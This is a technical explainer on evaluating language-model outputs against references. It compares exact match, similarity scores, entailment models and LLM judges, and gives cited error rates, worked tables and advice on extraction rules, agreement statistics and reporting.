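With labels from bad methods, the worst measure looks better than the best one. The gap between them may narrow partly by chance, because Ilia and Aziz chose the best and worst measures by the human labels, on only about 100 answers each. Other labels would therefore tend to bring the two closer together, but chance alone wouldn't be expected to reverse their order. The medium row covers 11 combinations because one had no method in that group.

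The most extreme case is entropy on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to TriviaQA questions. It had the lowest AUROC of the seven under human labels, 0.67, but under the bad methods it averaged 0.96, with an average rank of 1.3. This is probably because wordy answers do badly under both entropy and the bad methods. This version of entropy treats every different string as a different answer, so a wordy model can look uncertain even if its ten sampled answers all mean the same thing. Exact match and strict BLEU cut-offs reject wordy answers for similar reasons.

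The problem remains even when a method agrees closely with people. Some methods with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 reproduced the human ranking of the uncertainty measures much better than others. On Llama 3.1 8B's TriviaQA answers, for instance, ROUGE-L's errors at a cut-off of 0.1 seemed to penalize the model's stated confidence more than the LLM judges' errors did. GPT-5.4 mini's errors seemed to penalize the probability of the answer more. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking automatic labels within the experiment that will use them, by comparing the resulting rankings with those from human labels. About 100 human labels per combination were enough to tell good methods from bad ones.

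Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published between 2020 and 2026. Of these, 61 judged correctness automatically, but only 14 of the 61 compared the automatic verdicts with human ones. Overlap metrics such as ROUGE appeared in 28% of the 67 papers and LLM judges in 39%. Some newer work has dropped ROUGE because of these findings. *CHORD* (2026), which presents a hallucination detector, takes its labels from an LLM judge. The judge first classes each answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, so that admitting uncertainty doesn't count as a confident error.

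## When is exact match itself wrong?

When a similarity score and exact match disagree, exact match can be wrong. Suppose the question is where a man in a photograph is holding his hand, the reference is "chin", and a model answers "On his chin". The answer scores 0 on string exact match and 0.50 on ROUGE-1, but a human reader would call it right.

String exact match can mark a right answer wrong because of its wording (a false rejection), but it rarely marks a wrong answer right (a false acceptance). The share of right answers it rejects depends on how a model words them, so it can misrank models for the same reason an average similarity score can.

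### Right answers that fail the comparison

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues collected 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. Some only had extra words, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the reference was "1995". Exact match also rejects answers written by people. On the reading-comprehension questions introduced in *SQuAD* (2016), one person's answer exactly matched at least one of the other people's answers only 77.0% of the time. Most mismatches came from optional words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

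The same correct answer can also be written in different forms, such as "8 September 2010" and "September 8, 2010" (*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, 2023). Cleaning up the text before comparing it doesn't always help. For example, deleting the hyphen turns "s-block" into "sblock", which still doesn't match "s block". Numbers are harder, because a checker must convert units to recognize that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes", as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Accuracy to Robustness*.

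Exact match is sometimes wrong because the reference is incomplete. One question asks for a former name of Beijing, and the only reference answer is "Peking", so exact match would reject "Jicheng", which is also correct.

Finally, an answer can be true but less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960" or "seal" for "gray seal". Class accuracy also marks "seal" as wrong, which is a mistake only if the task doesn't require the species. Hierarchical precision and recall would give the answer partial credit.

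Label extraction can fix the errors caused by extra words and variant forms, but it can't add a missing alternative to the reference or determine how specific a class should be.

### Twelve models on VQAv2

In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such errors on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. They asked 12 vision-language models to answer in short words or phrases if possible, then ranked them by average score under each of two scoring methods.

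One method was VQAv2's official scoring program. Ten people have answered each question, and *VQA* (2015), the paper that introduced the task, defines the score of an answer as

min(number of people who gave exactly that answer / 3, 1)

The program averages this over the ten ways of leaving one person out. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the program first converts both texts to lowercase, turns number words into digits, removes articles and full stops, and replaces most other punctuation with spaces. The metric is exact string match with partial credit for answers that few people gave.

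In the other method, GPT-4o judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference. Zhang, Su and colleagues developed the prompt from their corrections of the official scores. Agreement between GPT-4o's verdicts and human verdicts was 0.95.

GPT-4o, also one of the models tested, scored 32% under the official rules and 88% with the human corrections. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the 12 models was 0.09. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, but the correlations on two other question sets were also low, at 0.19 and 0.00.

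The paper prints six right answers that scored 0. The last two columns are worked out from the official clean-up rules:

| Reference | Answer | Answer after clean-up | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| chin | On his chin. | on his chin | 0.50 |
| 2 | Two sinks. | 2 sinks | 0.67 |
| log | Log fence | log fence | 0.67 |
| blue and yellow and silver | Blue, yellow, and silver. | blue yellow and silver | 0.89 |
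| street lights | Streetlights | streetlights | 0 |
| svanemollen | Svanemøllen | svanemøllen | 0 |

ROUGE-1 gives partial credit to four of the six, so those four disagreements are evidence against string exact match. ROUGE-1 fails on the other two because of their spelling. Zhang, Su and colleagues didn't rank the models by ROUGE, so the 0.09 doesn't show that ROUGE would have ranked them better.

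They also rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The models' accuracy on these correlated at 0.85 with GPT-4o's ranking on the open questions. Marking answers strictly right or wrong therefore works well enough when the model picks from a fixed list.

(One figure in the paper is hard to reconcile with the rest. It blames the scoring for about 66% of GPT-4o's apparent errors, but going from 32% to 88% recovers 56 of the 68 lost points, or 82%. Partial credit may explain some of the difference.)

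There were good reasons for the official rule. *VQA* rejects word embeddings because they often group "left" with "right", and BLEU and ROUGE because they suit longer texts. *StaR-KVQA* (2025) still uses the rule for the same reasons. It worked when models were trained to produce bare answers, but chat models tend to add words. VQAv2 is also less important now. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift since 2025 from short questions about images to tests of spatial and embodied skills.

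### An earlier reversal

Kamalloo and colleagues had found much the same with text questions in 2023. They compared 12 systems, most of which searched Wikipedia for answers, on 301 questions from NQ-Open. Two of the authors judged every answer without knowing which system had written it, and a third person settled disagreements.

| System | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
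| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 27.5 | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 50.5 | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 52.3 | 58.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 62.6 | 73.1% |

InstructGPT, an early chat-style model, had the two lowest exact-match scores of the 12 systems, but human judges rated it best when its prompt included examples. They rated DPR worst, even though it copies its answers from Wikipedia passages, which suits exact match.

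The reversal occurred because exact match rejected right answers from InstructGPT more often than from DPR. Assuming every answer that matched was right, it rejected 82% of InstructGPT's right answers when the model was given no examples, and 22% of DPR's.

Word-overlap F1, which is essentially ROUGE-1 F1, also penalizes extra words and didn't solve the problem. Its Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.37, compared with 0.23 for exact match.

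Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 rejected answers by the cause of rejection. Half meant the same as the reference, 20.6% answered questions with many possible answers, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference. Ambiguous questions and wrong references accounted for the remaining 14%.

### How often rule-based checkers reject right answers

Recent measurements come mostly from mathematics, where developers train models by rewarding right answers. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference, using rules to match equivalent fractions and other differences in notation. This is much more lenient than string exact match, but it still rejects many right answers.

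Huang and colleagues tested three such checkers on answers to problems from four collections, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard (these agreed with human verdicts with a kappa of 0.93 on a sample of 1,000). More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right. But the checkers also rejected 14% of right answers on average, and up to 22% on the hardest collection. On general science questions, one checker rejected 53% of right answers. Right answers from stronger models were rejected more often, because these models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder to compare.

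*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right, and a manual review of 200 of those found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the abstract's wording suggests a share of all responses. The model wrote about a million responses, so the checker rejected at least roughly 10% of the right answers. The main causes of these wrong rejections were natural language in the answer or the reference, then formatting and notation.

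Small differences in set-up have large effects. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their value and ran them through four checkers. The share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, depending on the checker. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of reference and rewritten answers. In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, often just a full stop or line break at the end. Real models don't produce these rewrites at equal rates, so the percentages aren't estimates of lost accuracy. Still, a label such as "spam." could fail because of its full stop.

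*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that when rule-based answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

### Wrong answers that pass

A wrong reference can make exact match reject a right answer and accept a wrong one. For example, Kamalloo and colleagues examined a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico. The reference was "K'iche", but the right answer is "Mestizos". Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, which classify single steps of maths solutions.

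Suppose 10% of the labels in a spam test are wrong. A perfect classifier then scores 90%. A model that has learned the labellers' mistakes scores 100%, although it is right about only 90% of the emails. Class accuracy and similarity scores both have this problem, because they compare outputs with the same labels.

Collecting several references doesn't always help. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) notes that people sometimes give opposite answers to the same question, such as "left" and "right". If four people say "left" and six say "right", the VQA formula gives both answers full marks.

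Lucky guesses also pass. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among C classes on the rest, its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/C

If a model guesses at random between two classes whenever it doesn't know the answer, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to knowing only 60% of the answers. A model can also produce the right labels without learning the rule being tested. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where models should infer a general rule, but only their predicted labels are checked. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels case by case and never stated a rule. The labels were right, so this is a false acceptance only if the test is meant to measure reasoning. Similarity scores don't detect lucky guesses either, because the text "left" is the same whether the model guessed or knew the answer.

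Loose matching rules can produce larger errors. If a rule accepts any answer that contains the correct label, a model that always answers "not spam" gets 100%, because "not spam" contains "spam". Requiring whole words would stop "irrelevant" from passing as "relevant", but it would still accept "not spam" for "spam".

Xin measured a similar fault in a checker that allows a relative error of one in 10,000. When an answer was off by one, the checker always rejected it if the reference was below 10,000 and always accepted it if the reference was 10,000 or higher. If a test used five-digit numbers as class codes, this checker would always accept a code that was off by one.

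### Short code, where exact match did well

Strict matching can still be better than the usual similarity scores. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2022), Liguori, Improta and colleagues had two older models write short pieces of code for software exploits in assembly language and Python, and judged by hand whether each piece did what its description specified. Exact match and edit distance followed these human judgments best, while BLEU-4 and ROUGE-4 did badly, according to *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (2025), a survey of metrics by Oliva, Correia and colleagues.

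The table gives the Pearson correlation between each metric and those verdicts, answer by answer, for the two models:

| Metric | Assembly | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.42, 0.54 |
| Edit similarity | 0.72, 0.68 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.72, 0.66 | 0.43, 0.48 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.49, 0.48 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.13, 0.09 |
| ROUGE-4 F1 | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.15, 0.10 |

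Exact match was the best metric for assembly and edit similarity was the best for Python, but the survey merges the two languages. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-4 are also weak comparisons here because the assembly snippets average only 4.75 tokens. ROUGE-4 gives 0 even to a perfect copy of a short snippet such as "add EAX, EBX". BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1, which match single words, do much better and come close to edit similarity on assembly.

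Exact match accepted no incorrect assembly or Python code. It rejected 21% of the correct assembly code and 57% of the correct Python code, because Python has more ways to write the same thing. Since exact match only gives a pass or fail, its AUROC is 1 minus half the sum of its false-rejection and false-acceptance rates, or 0.90 for assembly and 0.72 for Python.

Both kinds of metric misjudge answers when the reference is the assembly instruction "jz", which makes a program jump if a result is zero. "je" does exactly the same, and "jnz" does the opposite. Exact match rejects both. Edit similarity gives "je" 0.50 and "jnz" 0.67, so the opposite scores higher than the synonym.

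### Which verdict to doubt

If an answer matches the reference exactly and a similarity score is still low, the similarity score is wrong. This happens when BLEU-4 gives 0 to a correct short label. A failed match is much weaker evidence, as these figures show. Most are calculated from the published averages, on the assumption that every accepted answer was right:

| Answers | Right answers rejected | Rejected answers that were right |
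|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | 21% | 19% |
| DPR, text questions | 22% | 24% |
| Maths, checker tested by Xu and colleagues | at least 10% | 38.5% |
| Python code | 57% | 45% |
| InstructGPT without examples, text questions | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, VQAv2 | 64% | 82% |

For the two chat-style models, most rejected answers were right. When string exact match gives 0 and a similarity score is high, a tester therefore has to identify the class before deciding which metric is wrong:

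| Reference | Answer | String exact match | Class accuracy | ROUGE-1 F1 | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spam | It is spam | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | String exact match |
| The vehicle ahead is turning left | The vehicle ahead is turning right | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | ROUGE-1 |
| The vehicle ahead is turning left | It will go left | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | String exact match and ROUGE-1 |
| gray seal | seal | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | Depends on the task |
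| not spam (the email is spam) | spam | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | The reference |

In the third row, string exact match and ROUGE-1 both give a correct answer a low score, so low scores on both don't prove that an answer is wrong. In the last row, ROUGE-1 would still be 0.67 if the label were correct and the answer wrong, so the score doesn't show that the answer is right.

When a similarity score and class accuracy disagree, the similarity score is usually wrong. The exceptions are cases where the reference is wrong or incomplete, a vaguer answer deserves some credit, or the extraction rule has extracted the wrong class.

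## How should a class given in free text be scored?

To calculate class accuracy from free text, a tester must turn each output into a class or a right-or-wrong verdict. The five usual procedures fail in different ways:

| Procedure | Cost | Typical mistake | An answer that names no class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the output to the class names | Control over the model's decoding | The model may classify worse without room to reason | Can't occur, because a refusal turns into a guess |
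| Extract the class by rule, then use exact match | Almost none | The rule misreads negations and unforeseen wording | Goes down as "no class" and counts as wrong |
| Take the class name with the nearest embedding | A small network | Opposite classes have similar vectors | Gets a class anyway, unless the tester sets a minimum similarity |
| Test which class the text entails | A medium-sized network, run once per class | The network misjudges partial answers | Entails no class and counts as wrong |
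| Ask an LLM judge for a verdict | One LLM call per answer | The judge accepts vague answers | Counts as wrong, if the prompt says so |

### Restricting the output

Some software can limit a model, at each step, to tokens that continue one of the class names. Every output is then a valid label, so exact string match equals class accuracy. But the model can't write any reasoning first, and it has to pick a class, such as "left" or "right", even if it can't see the image.

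In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) had two LLMs judge answers under this kind of restriction, allowing them to write only 1 for a match with the reference or 0 for a mismatch. The published figures imply that GPT-4o accepted 82% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones, while Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63% of each, which is no better than chance. Balamurali and Cheng blame the restriction for Llama's failure, but they give no results for Llama without it. It is safer to let the model reason freely and restrict only a final line that names the class.

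Asking for a format in the prompt is easier, but models don't always comply. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) had models name the repair for 200 car-warranty claims. They counted an output as usable if it contained an identifiable repair, and as correct if people rated its match with the reference at 0.8 or more out of 1. They report accuracy on usable outputs only. The last column below counts unusable outputs as wrong.

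| Model | In the required format | Usable | Right, of usable outputs | Right, of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0% | 8.0% | 56.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, format in the prompt | 6.5% | 29.5% | 64.4% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-Instruct 7B, format in the prompt | 86.5% | 97.5% | 62.1% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

DeepSeek with the format prompt looks slightly better than Qwen on usable outputs, but it is 41.5 points worse over all 200 claims. The main accuracy figure should therefore count unparseable answers as wrong, and the paper should give their share next to it. Outputs that hit the length limit also counted as unusable, so a higher limit might have made some of DeepSeek's usable. Giving unparseable answers a default class is worse than counting them as wrong or leaving them out, because if the default is "not spam", a model that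 returns nothing gets credit for every legitimate email.

### Writing an extraction rule

When the model answers in its own words, a short rule can handle most outputs:

1. Convert the text to lowercase and remove punctuation and line breaks.
2. If the prompt asked for a final line such as "Class: left", read only that line.
3. Search for the class names as whole words, longest first, and delete each match before searching for shorter names. "Not spam" then can't also count as "spam".
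4. If exactly one class turns up, take it. Otherwise record "no class".

This rule still classifies "It isn't spam" as "spam", and it assigns no single class to "not left but right". Extra patterns can fix such cases, but the tester should finalize the patterns before comparing models, because any added after reading one model's errors will mostly help that model. Outputs with no class can go to an LLM that must identify the class named in the text. If that LLM isn't given the reference, the reference can't influence its choice.

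Even a crude rule can agree with human judges far better than exact match does. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic verdicts with human ones on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Agreement, measured by Scott's π (which has the same scale as kappa), was about 0.32 for exact match and 0.64 for a rule that accepts any answer containing a reference answer. The second rule also ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. It suits trivia answers better than labels such as "spam" and "not spam", because one of those labels contains the other.

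### Nearest class names and entailment

A tester can use an embedding model to compare the output with every class name, then pick the class with the highest cosine similarity. Choosing among the classes this way needs no cut-off, because a high baseline raises all their cosines alike. The method works best when the classes are about different subjects, so that "a football result" is assigned to "sport" rather than "politics". It works badly for "left" and "right". It also assigns a class to non-answers such as "I can't tell from this image". To reject these, the tester needs a minimum similarity or a minimum lead over the second-best class, tuned on hand-labelled answers.

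Entailment models can tell opposites apart more reliably. A tester writes one sentence per class, such as "The car is turning left", and picks the class whose sentence has the highest entailment probability, provided that probability is above 0.5.

Balamurali and Cheng's network estimates the probability that the question with the model's answer entails the question with the reference. A second version adds a flag for whether the answer contains the reference word for word, and combines the flag with the probability by logistic regression. Unlike CAP, neither version checks whether the reference entails the answer, so a correct answer with extra detail needn't lose points.

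They tested both versions on 3,000 answers, from five models to 600 questions, with three human verdicts on each. The last two columns below are worked out from the published accuracy, F1 and correlation:

| Scorer | Agreement with people | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 28.6% | 2% | under 1% |
| BERTScore above 0.5 | 48.8% | 33% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verdict | 56.2% | 63% | 63% |
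| BEM, a small network trained to compare answers | 82.3% | 87% | 32% |
| Entailment | 83.6% | 81% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, verdict | 83.6% | 82% | 13% |
| Entailment and word-for-word flag | 84.5% | 83% | 12% |

About 73% of the answers were right, so a scorer that accepted every answer would have agreed with people 73% of the time. BEM's 82.3% agreement looks close to the best result, but BEM accepted nearly a third of the wrong answers.

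The combined scorer beat GPT-4o by 27 answers out of 3,000, which is best treated as a tie. The result is still useful because the entailment network is orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-4o. GPT-4o might have done better if it had been allowed to reason before giving its verdict. (The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 89.9%, which doesn't match its results table.) The BERTScore row is less trustworthy. Its results are almost identical to BLEURT's, which Balamurali and Cheng attribute to the shared cut-off, but two such different metrics are unlikely to agree on nearly every answer.

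Accuracy also depended on the subject. The four best methods were 65% to 74% accurate on medical exam questions, while the best of them exceeded 90% on reading comprehension.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

A judge that returns "correct" or "incorrect" avoids the partial credit that the driving rubric gives for explanations. But the verdict doesn't show which class the model chose, so it isn't enough to build a confusion matrix.

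Thakur and colleagues deliberately chose an easy test. Individual human judges agreed with the majority human verdict 98.5% of the time, with a Scott's π of 0.96. The best LLM judges reached a π of 0.87 or 0.88, and their overall scores for models differed from the human scores by up to 5 points. Some LLM judges with more than 90% agreement differed by over 10 points.

To measure leniency, Thakur and colleagues assume that a judge gives the proper verdict with probability P_c and otherwise says "correct" with probability P₊. It then accepts a share (1 − P_c) × P₊ of wrong answers and rejects a share (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊) of right ones:

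| Judge | P_c | P₊ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | under 1% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

All but JudgeLM lean towards "correct". For a model with true accuracy a, the judge would report

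P_c × a + (1 − P_c) × P₊

Llama 3 70B would thus score a model with 60% accuracy at about 64% and one with 90% accuracy at 90%, so leniency raises the scores of weak models most. As with average similarity, the ranking of models doesn't change if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. This may explain why Mistral 7B, a poor judge of single answers, ranked the nine models with a correlation of 0.98.

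How often an LLM judge catches an error also depends on the kind of error. In a hand-annotated sample, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI". Llama 3 70B caught 96.6% and 23.3%. A wrong class is more like a wrong name, so judges should usually catch it, but they may well accept a vague answer such as "the car is turning" when the reference is "turning left".

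These judges are old now, but Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) found in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* that the set-up still matters. They had judges rate short answers from 1 to 5. Four small open models gave answers known to be correct a 4 or 5 in 97.5% of cases when they saw the reference, and in 73.3% when they didn't. With the reference, the gap between the average ratings of correct and wrong answers grew from 1.59 to 3.30 points. Without it, the four judges agreed poorly with one another (Krippendorff's α, another measure corrected for chance, was 0.235).

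Guerra and colleagues then showed judges the same answer with and without six invented responses attributed to other people. With Mistral 7B as the judge, six correct responses multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.9, and six wrong ones divided them by the same factor. Ratings from GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4-mini shifted in the opposite direction, and those from Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed on one of the three question sets. The judges didn't see the reference in this part of the study, and they gave ratings rather than verdicts, so the effect may be smaller when a judge only compares an answer with a reference. An evaluator can easily avoid it by including only the question, the reference and one answer in each prompt.

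A judge may also favour models from its own family. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2024) tested 20 probability-based scorers, including versions of GPTScore, on summaries of 500 documents from each of two news collections. The scorers tended to give higher scores to summaries from their own underlying model, especially when they compared a summary with the source document instead of a reference. The size of this bias may not carry over to judges that write a verdict, but even a modest bias could matter. If a judge accepts every right answer, 10% of other models' wrong answers and 20% of its own family's wrong answers, then of two models that are each right 60% of the time, the one from the judge's family would score 68% and the other 64%. Using a judge from a family that isn't in the test avoids the problem, and so does checking the acceptance rates for each model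 by hand.

LLM judges can be too strict. Mo and colleagues inspected 81 repair recommendations that GPT-4o mini had scored below 0.8 and found that many differed from the reference only in wording or level of detail. Judges' agreement with people also varies between studies. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of research on describing code in words, lists one study in which judges' scores correlated with people's at 0.590 to 0.839.

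### Where fixed cut-offs come from

Some researchers use a similarity cut-off from earlier work instead of a judge. Khan and Filkov (2026), in *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability*, write that recent studies suggest a BERTScore above 0.6 or a BLEU-4 above 0.4 indicates very good performance. These numbers are easy to copy without the paper's caveats. Khan and Filkov say that no cut-off is universally accepted, and they used the scores only to choose between models, relying on people to check quality.

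Khan and Filkov cite four papers for the cut-offs, and two of them offer little support. *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data* (Ahmed, Bird and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 8 to 27 out of 100 for code summaries on a variant of BLEU, so none would count as very good. *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2024) does fit cut-offs to human ratings, using 210 summaries of Java code. Its BERTScore cut-off is 0.89 if more than 90% of the accepted summaries must be good, and 0.49 if the goal is the best F1. Both cut-offs are defensible for the same metric and data, and neither is 0.6.

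A BERTScore cut-off can become meaningless when the network changes. Khan and Filkov calculated BERTScore with bert-base-uncased. Ouf and colleagues' pairs of user stories with different meanings averaged 0.60 with that network, so a cut-off of 0.6 might accept about half of them. The same pairs averaged 0.81 with roberta-large, so most would probably pass.

The task matters just as much. Guerra and colleagues calculated BERTScore for four models on several sets of questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, answers the models wrote after seeing six wrong responses averaged 0.339. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, answers they wrote after seeing six correct responses averaged 0.168. A cut-off between those values would tend to accept answers from the first group and reject answers from the second. Sentence length also matters, because a wrong class lowers the score less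 in a longer sentence.

Even with the same task and network, the share of accepted answers that are right depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a cut-off accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time, about 90% of its accepted answers are right. If it is right 20% of the time, only half of them are.

### Checking a scorer on 100 answers

A tester who wants to use a cut-off, or any other automatic scorer, should first compare it with human verdicts on the task at hand. Suppose people label 100 answers and find 70 right and 30 wrong, and a similarity cut-off gives these results:

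| | Right, according to people | Wrong, according to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off accepts | 68 | 21 | 89 |
| Cut-off rejects | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The cut-off agrees with people on 68 + 9 = 77 answers. An agreement of 77% sounds decent, but accepting everything would give 70%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two sets of verdicts would reach by chance:

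κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.77, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated but each kept its totals of "right" and "wrong". Both verdicts would then be "right" with probability 0.70 × 0.89 = 0.623 and "wrong" with probability 0.30 × 0.11 = 0.033, so p_e is 0.656. Kappa is (0.77 − 0.656)/(1 − 0.656), or 0.33.

Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to Scott's π because of theoretical objections to kappa. Scott's π replaces the two acceptance rates, 70% and 89%, with their average. That raises p_e to 0.674 and gives a π of 0.29, so choosing π over kappa makes little difference here.

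Neither number shows the direction of the errors. The cut-off accepts 21 of the 30 wrong answers, or 70%, and puts the model's accuracy at 89% instead of 70%. A different scorer might accept 49 of the 70 right answers and 2 of the 30 wrong ones. It would also agree with people on 77 answers, but its kappa would be 0.54 and it would put the accuracy at 51%. The tester therefore needs kappa and both error rates.

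The 70% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 30 wrong answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 83%. Labelling more wrong answers would narrow this interval. If the tester deliberately selects wrong answers, the two error rates remain valid, but the overall agreement and kappa no longer describe the full test.

### What to publish

For a classification task, the main result should be class accuracy over all outputs, along with a confusion matrix that has a column for answers without a class. This invented example covers 100 emails:

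| Reference | Model says "spam" | Model says "not spam" | No class |
|---|---|---|---|
| spam | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| not spam | 6 | 50 | 4 |

The accuracy is 80%. Leaving out the ten unparseable answers would raise it to 89%. The matrix also shows that the model found 75% of the spam and recognized 83% of the legitimate emails. Always answering "not spam" would have scored 60%.

Readers also need the extraction rule, preferably as code, and the results of the hand check. If an LLM extracts or judges the answers, the paper should give its exact version and prompt. Testers should compute similarity scores only on the explanation, after removing the class from the text. Reporting these scores separately for answers with the right and the wrong class would show whether explanations that score higher tend to come with the right class.

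Some practitioners would drop similarity scores. According to *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (AI Evals FAQ, 2025), they aren't useful in most applications. It recommends studying an application's errors, then writing pass-or-fail checks for them, in code where possible and with an LLM judge otherwise. In its example, a property assistant suggests viewings that aren't available, an error that code can catch but a similarity score would miss.

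The FAQ makes exceptions for search and recommendation, where the cosine between embeddings helps find related texts, and for measuring how varied a model's outputs are. Similarity scores are also reasonable when the score should give partial credit, as in ranking translation systems. In the warranty study, people graded free-text repairs on a six-step scale by how much of the reference each repair covered. The rank correlation with those grades was 0.73 for the cosine between BERT sentence embeddings, 0.72 for the LLM judge and 0.58 for BLEU.
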